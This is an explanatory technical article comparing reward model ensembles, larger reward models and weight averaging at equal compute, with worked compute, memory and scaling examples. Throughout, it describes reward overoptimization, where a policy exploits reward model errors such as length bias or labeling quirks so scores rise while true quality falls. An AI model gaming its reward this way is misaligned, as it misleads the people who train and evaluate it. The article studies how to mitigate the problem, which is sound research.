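# Reward model ensembles, larger reward models and weight averaging compared at equal compute

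## What problem do reward ensembles and larger reward models address?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model to predict their choices. The developers then train a second language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. They use a reward model for this step because training needs far more judgements than people could supply.

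A reward model's scores are sometimes wrong, and training pushes the policy toward responses that score too high. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization. A developer with spare compute can try to reduce it by scoring each response with several reward models (an ensemble), by approximating an ensemble with less compute, or by training one larger reward model.

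### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the reward model for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each pair in a ranking became a comparison, so nine responses gave 36. The team took a fine-tuned GPT-3, removed its last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, and had the network output a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y.

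The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the labelers' choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimizes the average of the following loss over all pairs, with y⁺ the response that the labeler preferred and y⁻ the other one:

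loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. This complicates combining scores from several models, since each model's scores can be offset by a different constant.

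Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so on ordinary responses the reward models predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler did. Their predictions become less reliable when the responses are unusual.

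### Best-of-n, PPO and KL distance

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the policy's weights, unlike best-of-n. At each of thousands of steps, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a small update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

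PPO runs usually include a charge for moving away from the starting policy π₀. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts with this reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

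Averaged over responses drawn from the new policy, the logarithm in that penalty is the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence):

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E over y from π of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is zero when the two are identical. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of 1 nat means that the new policy's responses are, in a geometric average, about 2.7 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. Papers on overoptimization plot quality against this divergence, which they use to gauge how strongly the policy has been optimized.

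For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 8.4 nats at n = 12,500. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) went no further because of the compute required. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 GPU-hours, and each additional nat multiplies n by about 2.7.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound on the true distance. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close when every response is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, which is more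 plausible for long free-form answers than for one-word answers.

KL distances are not comparable across optimization methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n to reach the same improvement or decline. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the distance without changing the score. Because 8 nats of best-of-n and 8 nats of PPO are different amounts of optimization, curves are comparable only within a method.

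### Why optimization finds the errors

Part of the answer is plain selection. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus some independent noise. Whoever picks the top score out of thousands picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. When quality and noise are both normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show, the expected true gain is the apparent gain multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

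With equal variances, only half of the apparent improvement is real. More optimization always helps a little under this model, so the model can't explain why true quality goes down.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, so the reward model may score length itself. This works until the policy produces answers much longer than any the labelers saw. They report that very long answers to questions that called for short ones were a real problem in other InstructGPT experiments.

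Stiennon and colleagues observed the decline using human judges. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, with optimization ranging from light to heavy, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse even as the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

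The same team also tested for specific errors using pairs of summaries in which one was obviously better. One test compared a post's title, the better summary, with the same title pasted in twice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, and the 6.7-billion one only 58.4%. Another test added "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The small model scored the original summary higher only 34.3% of the time, and the large one 74.5%. The larger model was therefore much better on one error and much worse on the other. These are hand-made tests of one model per size, and some of the difference may be an accident of the training run. That possibility is an argument for ensembles, because a second run might not repeat the accident.

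### Proxy and gold reward models

Measuring the decline properly takes many human judgements at many levels of optimization. To avoid collecting them, Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of humans and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team held out a tenth for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy while tracking the gold score, which let them fit formulas for how the gold score's peak moves with the proxy's size.

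Coste and colleagues rebuilt the set-up with open models to study ensembles. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. Most of the evidence on ensembles that readers will find comes from experiments of this kind, so it matters what these experiments leave out.

Human disagreement is one thing that labels based on gold scores leave out. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate the rate at which annotators disagree. Real disagreement has more structure than that. In one hard case from the Reddit work, seven labelers split four to three between a summary with an inaccuracy and an accurate one that missed the gist of the post.

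There is also a gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Using human labels doesn't close this gap. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that a policy trained on one group's labels has an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process, and that asking the same group to grade the result will not reveal this exploitation.

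A subtler problem is that the gold model is a neural network much like the proxies. If both overrate long answers, the experiment counts those answers as good. An ensemble can't remove errors that all the models share, so hiding those errors probably makes ensembles look better than they are. It may also do the same for large proxies, which are close to the gold model in size and, in the work of Gao and colleagues, share its architecture. It is hard to say which bias is bigger.

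### The options

A full ensemble consists of several complete reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All five started from the same pretrained model, so they are less independent than separately pretrained models would be. Training and scoring both take about five times as much compute as for one model.

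In a multi-head ensemble, one large network (the backbone) turns the prompt and response into a vector, and several small output layers (the heads) each turn that vector into a score. The backbone runs only once per response, so extra heads add almost no computation. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, describes a version whose heads are small neural networks on top of a pretrained language model. All the heads score the same vector, so none of them can use information that the backbone leaves out of it.

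LoRA ensembles are an intermediate option. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the backbone and trains a small correction to its weight matrices, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 correction to it has about 131,000 trained parameters. Each ensemble member has its own corrections and its own head. This saves a lot of memory, but the corrections change the computation inside the backbone, so each member still needs its own pass through it.

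Weight averaging involves training several reward models, as for a full ensemble, and then averaging their parameters into a single model of the original size. Scoring a response then takes the same compute as with one model. The merged model's score is generally not the average of the members' scores, because a neural network is not linear in its weights. The merged model also produces only one score per response, so it can't be used to measure disagreement between the members.

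The remaining option is to train one larger reward model on the same comparisons. Coste and colleagues argue that this is more expensive than an ensemble, because the larger model must first be pretrained, while an ensemble needs only more fine-tuning. That is true for a developer who already uses the largest pretrained model available, but others can fine-tune a larger model that already exists. Coste and colleagues' own experiments used Pythia, a public family of models in many sizes, and those in *RewardUQ* used a family that runs from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues, however, kept to 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly to save compute and partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

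### Combining the scores

An ensemble of k members gives k scores R₁, …, Rₖ for each response, and the policy needs one. Coste and colleagues compare three rules:

- Mean: (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- Minimum: the smallest Rᵢ
- Mean minus a variance penalty: mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − mean)²

Taking the mean offers limited protection, because one member's very high score can pull up the average. Taking the minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but it sometimes rejects good responses because of one low score. The variance penalty lowers a response's score when members disagree, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers call the minimum and the variance penalty conservative. Neither helps when every member overrates the same response by the same amount.

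The three rules can pick three different winners. Take four members, three candidate responses and λ = 0.5:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 5, −1 | **4** | −1 | −0.25 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| C | 4, 4, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | **2.25** |

The mean selects A, even though one member scored it −1. The minimum selects B, which no member scored highly. The variance penalty selects C only when λ is between about 0.14 and 0.67; it selects A below that range and B above it. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

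Because the training loss leaves an arbitrary constant in each member's scores, two members can agree on every comparison while one scores everything 3 points higher. The minimum rule would then rarely use the higher member's score, and the variance between members would be large even though they agree. *RewardUQ* handles this with an extra training term that pulls each member's scores toward zero, and calls it a crucial but often overlooked step.

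These options all draw on the same compute budget. Running five models of 1 billion parameters takes about as much compute as running one model of 5 billion, so a developer with enough for only one option needs to know which produces the best policy by the true measure.

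## What does it mean to spend the same compute?

Developers use compute to pretrain the language model underlying a reward model, to fine-tune it on comparisons, and to score every response the policy generates. They also need enough GPU memory to hold all the models, and time for the run to finish. Two options can be equal on one of these measures and differ fivefold on another.

### Counting operations

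The usual approximations come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A forward pass runs text through the model once and uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or piece of a word). Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. For N parameters and D tokens:

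scoring ≈ 2 × N × D

training ≈ 6 × N × D

Training and scoring compute are both proportional to model size N, so k models of size N use about as much compute as one model of size kN. Training on a token takes three times as much compute as scoring it, so fine-tuning uses more compute than scoring until the reward model has scored three times as many tokens as it trained on. Best-of-n can go far past that point. Coste and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes over 46,000 pairs, or 460,000 responses, and their largest test scored 12.5 million responses. If the responses were of similar length, scoring took about nine times as much compute as fine-tuning.

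The formulas leave out part of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that this part takes 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token, where the width is the length of the vector that represents a token. As a fraction of the rest of the forward pass, that is roughly context length / (12 × width). For 500 tokens and a width of 4,096, typical of a model with 7 billion parameters (7B), it adds 1%. For 32,000 tokens it adds about 65%, but only about 33% in a 35B model with a width of 8,192. At that length, five 7B models use about a quarter more compute than one 35B model.

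### Five options in one example

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, and each response is 500 tokens long, including its prompt. One pass over the data is 100 million tokens. During policy training, the reward model scores a million responses, or 500 million tokens. Each LoRA adapter has rank 16 and modifies every weight matrix in the layers of a 7B Llama model, so it has about 42 million parameters.

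The example's memory figures per parameter come from *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gives them for common training settings. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes, while one in training takes 16 because the GPU also holds its gradient, a more precise copy of the parameter and the optimizer's running averages. The memory columns cover only these items and leave out the intermediate results of each pass.

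| Option | Fine-tuning (10¹⁸ FLOPs) | Scoring (10¹⁸ FLOPs) | Sum | Memory to fine-tune | Memory to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 7B models | 21 | 35 | 56 | 112 GB, one at a time | 70 GB |
| One 35B model | 21 | 35 | 56 | 560 GB | 70 GB |
| One 7B backbone, five heads | 4.2 | 7 | 11 | 112 GB | 14 GB |
| One 7B backbone, five LoRA adapters | 14 | 35 | 49 | 15 GB, one at a time | 14 GB |
| Five 7B models averaged into one | 21 | 7 | 28 | 112 GB, one at a time | 14 GB |

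The full ensemble and the 35B model are equal on every measure except the memory needed for fine-tuning. The developer can train the ensemble's members one after another on the same two or three GPUs, while the 35B model needs at least seven 80 GB GPUs at once.

The right single model to compare with each lower-compute option depends on whether the budget counts fine-tuning, scoring or both. A five-head model uses about as much compute as an ordinary 7B model, so an experiment that compares those two is already compute-matched. Scoring with the adapter ensemble takes as much compute as scoring with a 35B model. The averaged model should be compared with a 35B model if fine-tuning is the constraint and with a 7B model if scoring is. If the budget counts both, the averaged model uses as much compute here as a single model of about 17B, though that size would change with the amount of scoring.

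The table's figures also depend on every option needing the same number of passes over the data, which isn't always true. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained each of three full members for three epochs and found that a three-head model needed only one. Fine-tuning the full ensemble therefore took about nine times as much computation as fine-tuning the three-head model, rather than the three times given by the formula alone.

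### Why five adapters need five passes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, give the number of parameters in each kind of ensemble. With M for the backbone, L for a head and A for an adapter, k members need:

- k(M + L) for a full ensemble
- M + kL for a multi-head ensemble
- M + kL + kA for a LoRA ensemble

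Because A is tiny compared with M, the LoRA ensemble needs almost as little memory as the multi-head one, but it needs substantially more computation.

In a layer with frozen weights W and input x, member i computes Wx plus its own correction BᵢAᵢx. All five members have the same x in the first layer, so the GPU can compute Wx once. Their outputs differ because their corrections do, so from the second layer on, each member has its own input, and the GPU has to multiply each input by the frozen weights separately. Those multiplications make up most of the arithmetic, as *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) also finds, because the corrections take much less computation.

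Software can run the five members as one batch, which means reading W from memory once instead of five times, but the amount of arithmetic stays the same. A developer could also put adapters only in the last few layers and share everything before them, though this would probably make the members less diverse. In the usual arrangement, every adapter on the shared base evaluates every training example itself. *Soft Specialists* (Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan, 2026) does this with an ensemble of language models rather than reward models.

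Adapters save some arithmetic in training. Half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights, and frozen weights don't need them. The other half carries the error signal back through the layers and is still needed. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) therefore counts 4N + 6N_LoRA FLOPs per token, where N_LoRA is the number of adapter parameters. This is about a third less than full fine-tuning requires.

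Much of that one-third saving can disappear if the adapters learn more slowly. In the same work, a 0.6B model with rank-8 adapters needed 1.56 times as many optimizer steps as full fine-tuning to reach the same level, and used 0.95 times the compute. At rank 64, it needed 1.13 times the steps and 0.85 times the compute. These are single runs on a reasoning task, so they are only a rough guide to reward models.

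The memory saving is more dependable. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a comparison in which full fine-tuning of a 7B Llama model took about 60 GB and LoRA fine-tuning took 23 GB. But Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone did not make a good reward model, because the backbone had never learned to predict rewards. So they first fine-tuned the whole backbone on one part of the data, then trained the adapters on the rest. With an even split, this would reduce the 14 in the table to about 9, but peak fine-tuning memory would return to 112 GB.

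### The reward model's share of a PPO run

Scoring is only one part of policy training. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *ReaL*, break a PPO iteration into six calls on four models. Besides the policy and the reward model, there is a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting policy used for the KL penalty, and a value model (or critic), which predicts how much reward a response will earn. If all four have N parameters and each batch gets one round of updates, the FLOPs per token are:

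- 2N for the policy to generate the response
- 2N each for the reward, reference and value models to process it
- 6N each to update the policy and the value model

The total is 20N, and the reward model accounts for a tenth of it. Five reward models would raise the total to 28N. This count excludes the compute used by vocabulary layers. Some implementations also add another forward pass of the policy, which makes the reward model's share a little smaller.

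Many implementations update several times on each batch. Coste and colleagues used four PPO epochs, which brings the total to 56N. The policy may also be much larger than the reward model. The table below covers both cases. It also includes timings that Mei and colleagues measured for a conventional schedule, in which all the GPUs work on one call at a time. The last column shows the increase if scoring took five times as long and nothing else changed.

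| Setting | Reward model's share | Increase with five |
|---|---|---|
| All models 7B, one round of updates (counted) | 10% | 40% |
| All models 7B, four rounds (counted) | 3.6% | 14% |
| 70B policy and reference, 7B reward and value (counted) | 1.8% | 7% |
| All models 7B (measured, 7.3 of 122.6 seconds) | 6.0% | 24% |
| 70B policy and reference, 7B reward and value (measured, 12.6 of 546.8 seconds) | 2.3% | 9% |

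With all models at 7B, the measured share is below the count mainly because generation takes a long time relative to its arithmetic. The policy produces one token at a time, and the GPU spends much of that time reading weights from memory. In the run that Li and colleagues timed, generation was about 11% of the arithmetic and 31% of the time. That run had no separate reward model, but the value model's forward pass, which is the same kind of work as a reward model's, took 38 of the step's 582 seconds. A step would take about 620 seconds with one added reward model of that size and about 770 with five, which is roughly a quarter longer.

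*RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of RLHF time, which would make the reward model's share even smaller. So in PPO, a fivefold increase in scoring compute usually adds only modestly to the run's total, particularly when the policy is large.

A larger reward model can require extra compute that an ensemble doesn't. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes the common practice of starting the value model as a copy of the reward model. With a 7B policy, replacing the 7B reward model with a 35B one raises total compute by 40%, the same increase as using five 7B reward models. If the value model also grows to 35B, the total rises to three times the original, because the developer has to train the value model as well as run it. The value model doesn't have to match the reward model's size, but an experiment that follows the common practice isn't compute-matched with an ensemble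 that keeps a 7B value model.

Best-of-n involves no updates, so the reward model accounts for a much larger share of the compute. If the policy and reward model each have N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and scoring it takes another 2N. Using five reward models instead of one therefore triples the total from 4N to 12N. Running time would increase by less, again because generation is slow. Even so, a best-of-n result for an ensemble needs a compute-matched comparison much more than a PPO result does.

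### Memory and waiting time

Limited memory can rule out an ensemble even when the developer has enough compute to run it. Zhang and colleagues tested a full ensemble of three 7B models with best-of-n but could not run it in PPO, because they would have had to load several reward models alongside everything else PPO needs.

At 16 bytes per parameter for models in training and 2 bytes for frozen ones, a PPO run with four 7B models needs 252 GB: 224 GB for the policy and value models and 28 GB for the two frozen models. Four more full reward models add 56 GB, or 22%, which is enough to make a nearly full set-up run out of GPU memory. Replacing the reward model with a 35B one adds the same amount, while four more LoRA adapters add about a third of a gigabyte. A developer can also keep the reward models in ordinary computer memory and load them onto the GPUs in turn once the responses are finished,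 but this takes more time.

The full ensemble can finish scoring sooner than a larger model, though the two may use similar GPU-hours. Its members don't depend on one another, so five groups of GPUs can score the same responses at the same time and communicate only to combine the scores. A model too large for one GPU has to be split into pieces that exchange intermediate results, and Mei and colleagues found that splitting models across too many GPUs caused substantial delays.

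### Who pays for pretraining?

The table of options leaves out the compute used for pretraining. Coste and colleagues accept that larger reward models overoptimize less, but they prefer an ensemble because pretraining a larger model takes so much compute.

They are clearly right if the developer has to do the pretraining. Pretraining a 35B model on a trillion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, ten thousand times as much compute as fine-tuning it in the example above, so the differences in the table are negligible by comparison.

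Usually, though, a larger checkpoint is already available. A company that has pretrained a 70B policy can start a 70B reward model from the same weights, even if it normally uses a 7B one. Coste and colleagues were in this position. Their policy was a 1.4B Pythia model, and their largest proxy reward model started from a model of the same size. The other two proxies started from far smaller Pythia models, so replacing either with a larger reward model would have required no additional pretraining.

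The argument applies fully to a frontier company whose policy and reward model both start from its largest model. Such a company can build an ensemble using only the compute needed for fine-tuning, but it has no model five times as large to fine-tune instead.

An ensemble's low compute use also depends on its members sharing a pretrained checkpoint. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work that found ensembles more effective when the members had been pretrained separately with different seeds. Pretraining five 7B models on a trillion tokens each takes as much compute as pretraining one 35B model on a trillion tokens. A developer who wants the extra independence therefore gives up the compute savings, unless several suitable checkpoints already exist.

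### When parameter counts mislead

For very small models, the parameter count is a poor guide to computation, because most of the parameters are in vocabulary matrices that add little to the compute needed for scoring. A language model has an input matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and usually an output matrix of the same size that turns the final vector into next-token probabilities. To read a token, the model looks up one row of the input matrix, which takes almost no arithmetic. A reward model doesn't need the output matrix, because it outputs a single score.

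In the models of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which had a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, the two matrices held between 15% and 67% of all parameters. Kaplan and colleagues leave them out of N. But *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that ignoring embeddings can also bias estimates for small language models, which do use the output matrix.

Coste and colleagues removed the output matrix from their Pythia models but still counted the input matrix. The last column below leaves out both matrices. Its values come from Kaplan and colleagues' formula, 12 × layers × width², with six layers of width 128 for Pythia 14M, six of width 512 for 70M and 24 of width 2,048 for 1.4B.

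| Pythia model | Size as a reward model | Parameters outside both matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 7M | 1.2M |
| 70M | 44M | 19M |
| 1.4B | 1.3B | 1.2B |

Going by the sizes in the middle column, the 44M model is about six times as large as the 7M model, but it does about 16 times the arithmetic. The ratio falls to about 12 on the longest texts in those experiments, where attention adds proportionally more to the smaller model's computation. Five 7M models have a nominal 35M parameters, close to 44M, but use only about a third of the 44M model's computation, so matching the two by parameter count would handicap the ensemble. Similarly, the 1.3B model is nominally about 30 times as large as the 44M model but does about 64 times the arithmetic.

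The distortion nearly disappears in large models. The 7B and 34B Llama configurations that Mei and colleagues list have about 7.0 and 33.2 billion parameters outside the vocabulary matrices, so five 7B models match one 34B model to within about 5%.

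## How much does a larger reward model help?

A developer who has enough compute for five 7B reward models can usually use one 35B model instead, so the relevant measure is how much a policy gains from a reward model about five times larger. The most direct evidence comes from the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, who varied the size of the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept its training data and the 1.2-billion-parameter policy fixed. They excluded two even smaller proxies, which did little better than chance.

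### Two formulas for the gold reward

The team plotted the gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. They then fitted one formula for each way of optimizing:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means an earlier decline. Both coefficients depend on the optimization method and on the reward model.

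The team chose these formulas because they fitted best among several it tried, not because a theory predicted them. It selected the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the formula predicted the results well when the team later extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't describe the very start of training.

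Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so

peak at d = α / (2β), with gold reward α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so

peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with gold reward β × e^(α/β − 1)

The gold reward returns to zero at twice the peak's d for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak's d for reinforcement learning. Beyond that point, the policy is worse by this measure than it was before optimization.

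As the proxy grows, β falls smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Gao and colleagues interpret this as growing robustness to responses unlike the training data. In reinforcement learning, α barely depends on size, and they got a clean fit by using one value for all the proxies. For best-of-n, α also changes with size. In reinforcement learning, a larger reward model therefore barely changes the rate of early improvement, but it makes heavy optimization less harmful.

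### A worked example

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without listing the values, so the numbers below are invented to show how the formulas behave. In each pair, the larger reward model has the same α and a 20% lower β.

| Method and reward model | α | β | KL distance at peak | Gold reward at peak | KL distance where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, smaller | 0.8 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 16 |
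| Best-of-n, larger | 0.8 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 1.00 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning, smaller | 0.6 | 0.25 | 16 | 1.01 | 122 |
| Reinforcement learning, larger | 0.6 | 0.20 | 55 | 1.48 | 403 |

The same 20% cut in β raises the peak gold reward by 25% in best-of-n and by 46% in reinforcement learning. It also moves the peak further out, so reaching it takes more compute. Best-of-n needs about 150 responses per prompt to reach 4 nats and about 1,400 to reach 6.3. Most of the benefit arrives earlier, however. At 150 responses, the larger reward model already gives a gold reward of 0.96, compared with 0.80 for the smaller one.

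If β falls in a straight line against the log of proxy size, a fivefold increase in size gives log 5 / log 1,000, or about 23%, of the total fall between the 3-million and 3-billion-parameter proxies. This is probably the experiment's most useful figure for comparing a larger model with a five-member ensemble. However, all the models are small by current standards, and the straight line can't continue forever, because β would reach zero at some finite size and the formula would then predict no decline at all.

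The experiment gives no evidence that size alone eliminates overoptimization. The team describe the gold reward as rising and then falling, and they report no reward model size at which the fall disappeared. In both formulas, the gold reward eventually declines if β is above zero.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Some later evidence comes from methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the policy serves as its own reward model. It uses the ordinary reward model loss, but the score of a response is λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where π is the policy, π₀ is its starting point, and λ is a constant that controls how far the policy moves from π₀.

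*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries at seven values of λ, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. The 1B model overoptimized almost at once and moved much further from its starting point under the same settings. The 6.9B model was less prone to decline, and with IPO it showed little or none.

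The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance. However, a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, and that is the best-of-n formula plus a constant term. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve in d but don't show which of the two formulas describes it.

The team also checked how well a response's length alone predicted the implicit score. Length explained far more of the 1B model's scores than of the larger models'. This fits the length-based explanation of overoptimization, since a low-capacity model seems to rely on the simplest feature.

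This evidence is limited because the policy and the reward model are one network. A 6.9B model is better than a 1B model at both generating and evaluating text, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Test accuracy and results after training

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers mostly compare reward models on fixed pairs of responses where the better one is already known. Larger reward models do better on some of these tests but not on others.

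Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons, which they built from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured the loss on three kinds of test:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse response reads well but contains an error or misses the question, the loss fell with both model size and data.
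- On objective tests, such as mathematics and coding, the 1.5B model never learned to generalize. The 7B model improved on some tests and got worse on others as training went on, and only the 72B model improved on all of them.
- On subjective tests, where people or GPT-4 chose the response they liked better, there was no trend with more data and no clear difference between 7B and 72B.

The adversarial result matters most for overoptimization, because a policy optimized hard against a reward model tends to produce polished but wrong answers. Wang and colleagues think subjective scores stayed flat partly because the judges preferred long, heavily formatted responses. Their larger models relied less on length and formatting, which lowers accuracy when the judges reward those features. After a statistical correction for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most subjective tests.

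They also used the 7B and 72B reward models for best-of-256 sampling, with responses from the same 7B policy. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, the 72B model picked clearly better responses. On AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark whose judge favours longer answers, the advantage appeared only after correcting for length. By the usual formula, best-of-256 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 4.5 nats from the original policy, so this tests mild optimization.

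The comparison is also not compute-matched. Generating and scoring a token with a 7B policy and a 7B reward model takes compute proportional to their combined 14 billion parameters, and replacing the reward model with a 72B one raises that to 79 billion. With the same total compute, the developer could have kept the 7B reward model and drawn about 1,440 responses per prompt instead of 256, or scored the 256 responses with ten 7B reward models, but Wang and colleagues tried neither.

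*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison of results after reinforcement learning. The team trained four policies with PPO against seven reward models and averaged each policy's results on 20 benchmarks. Three families of reward model, including the team's own POLAR, appear in two sizes. The table shows how many points the average changed when the larger model in each family replaced the smaller one.

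| Reward models | InternLM3 8B policy | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy | Qwen2.5 32B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B to 20B | +0.27 | −0.36 | +1.20 | +0.96 |
| Skywork, 8B to 27B | +0.42 | +0.22 | +0.80 | +0.56 |
| POLAR, 1.8B to 7B | +0.58 | +3.62 | +0.55 | +1.92 |

The larger reward model did better in eleven of twelve cases. In the two ordinary families, the average gain is only about half a point for roughly three times the parameters. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise, though noise would be unlikely to favour the larger model so consistently. The results don't include curves of quality against KL distance, so we can't tell whether a larger reward model raised the peak or only postponed the decline.

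The same experiments give a good reason to distrust test accuracy. The two POLAR models scored about the same on preference tests, yet the Llama policy scored 3.6 points higher with the 7B model. Rafailov and colleagues similarly found that, among their models of the same size, accuracy on held-out comparisons was not a useful predictor of the resulting policy's quality.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their sizes and amounts of data, and found weak evidence for it. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues took their validation labels from the same gold model that later scored the policy, while ordinary preference benchmarks can be very unlike the task the policy trains on. Either way, a ranking on a public benchmark isn't enough to choose between a larger reward model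 and an ensemble.

### When more data is worth more than more parameters

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance, and the larger ones did not need much less data to pass this threshold, though the team notes that other experiments at OpenAI had a different result for the larger proxies. Above the threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

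Training longer on the same comparisons did not make up for having too few of them. A reward model that guesses at random has a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons used the same compute as the four passes and gave 0.655.

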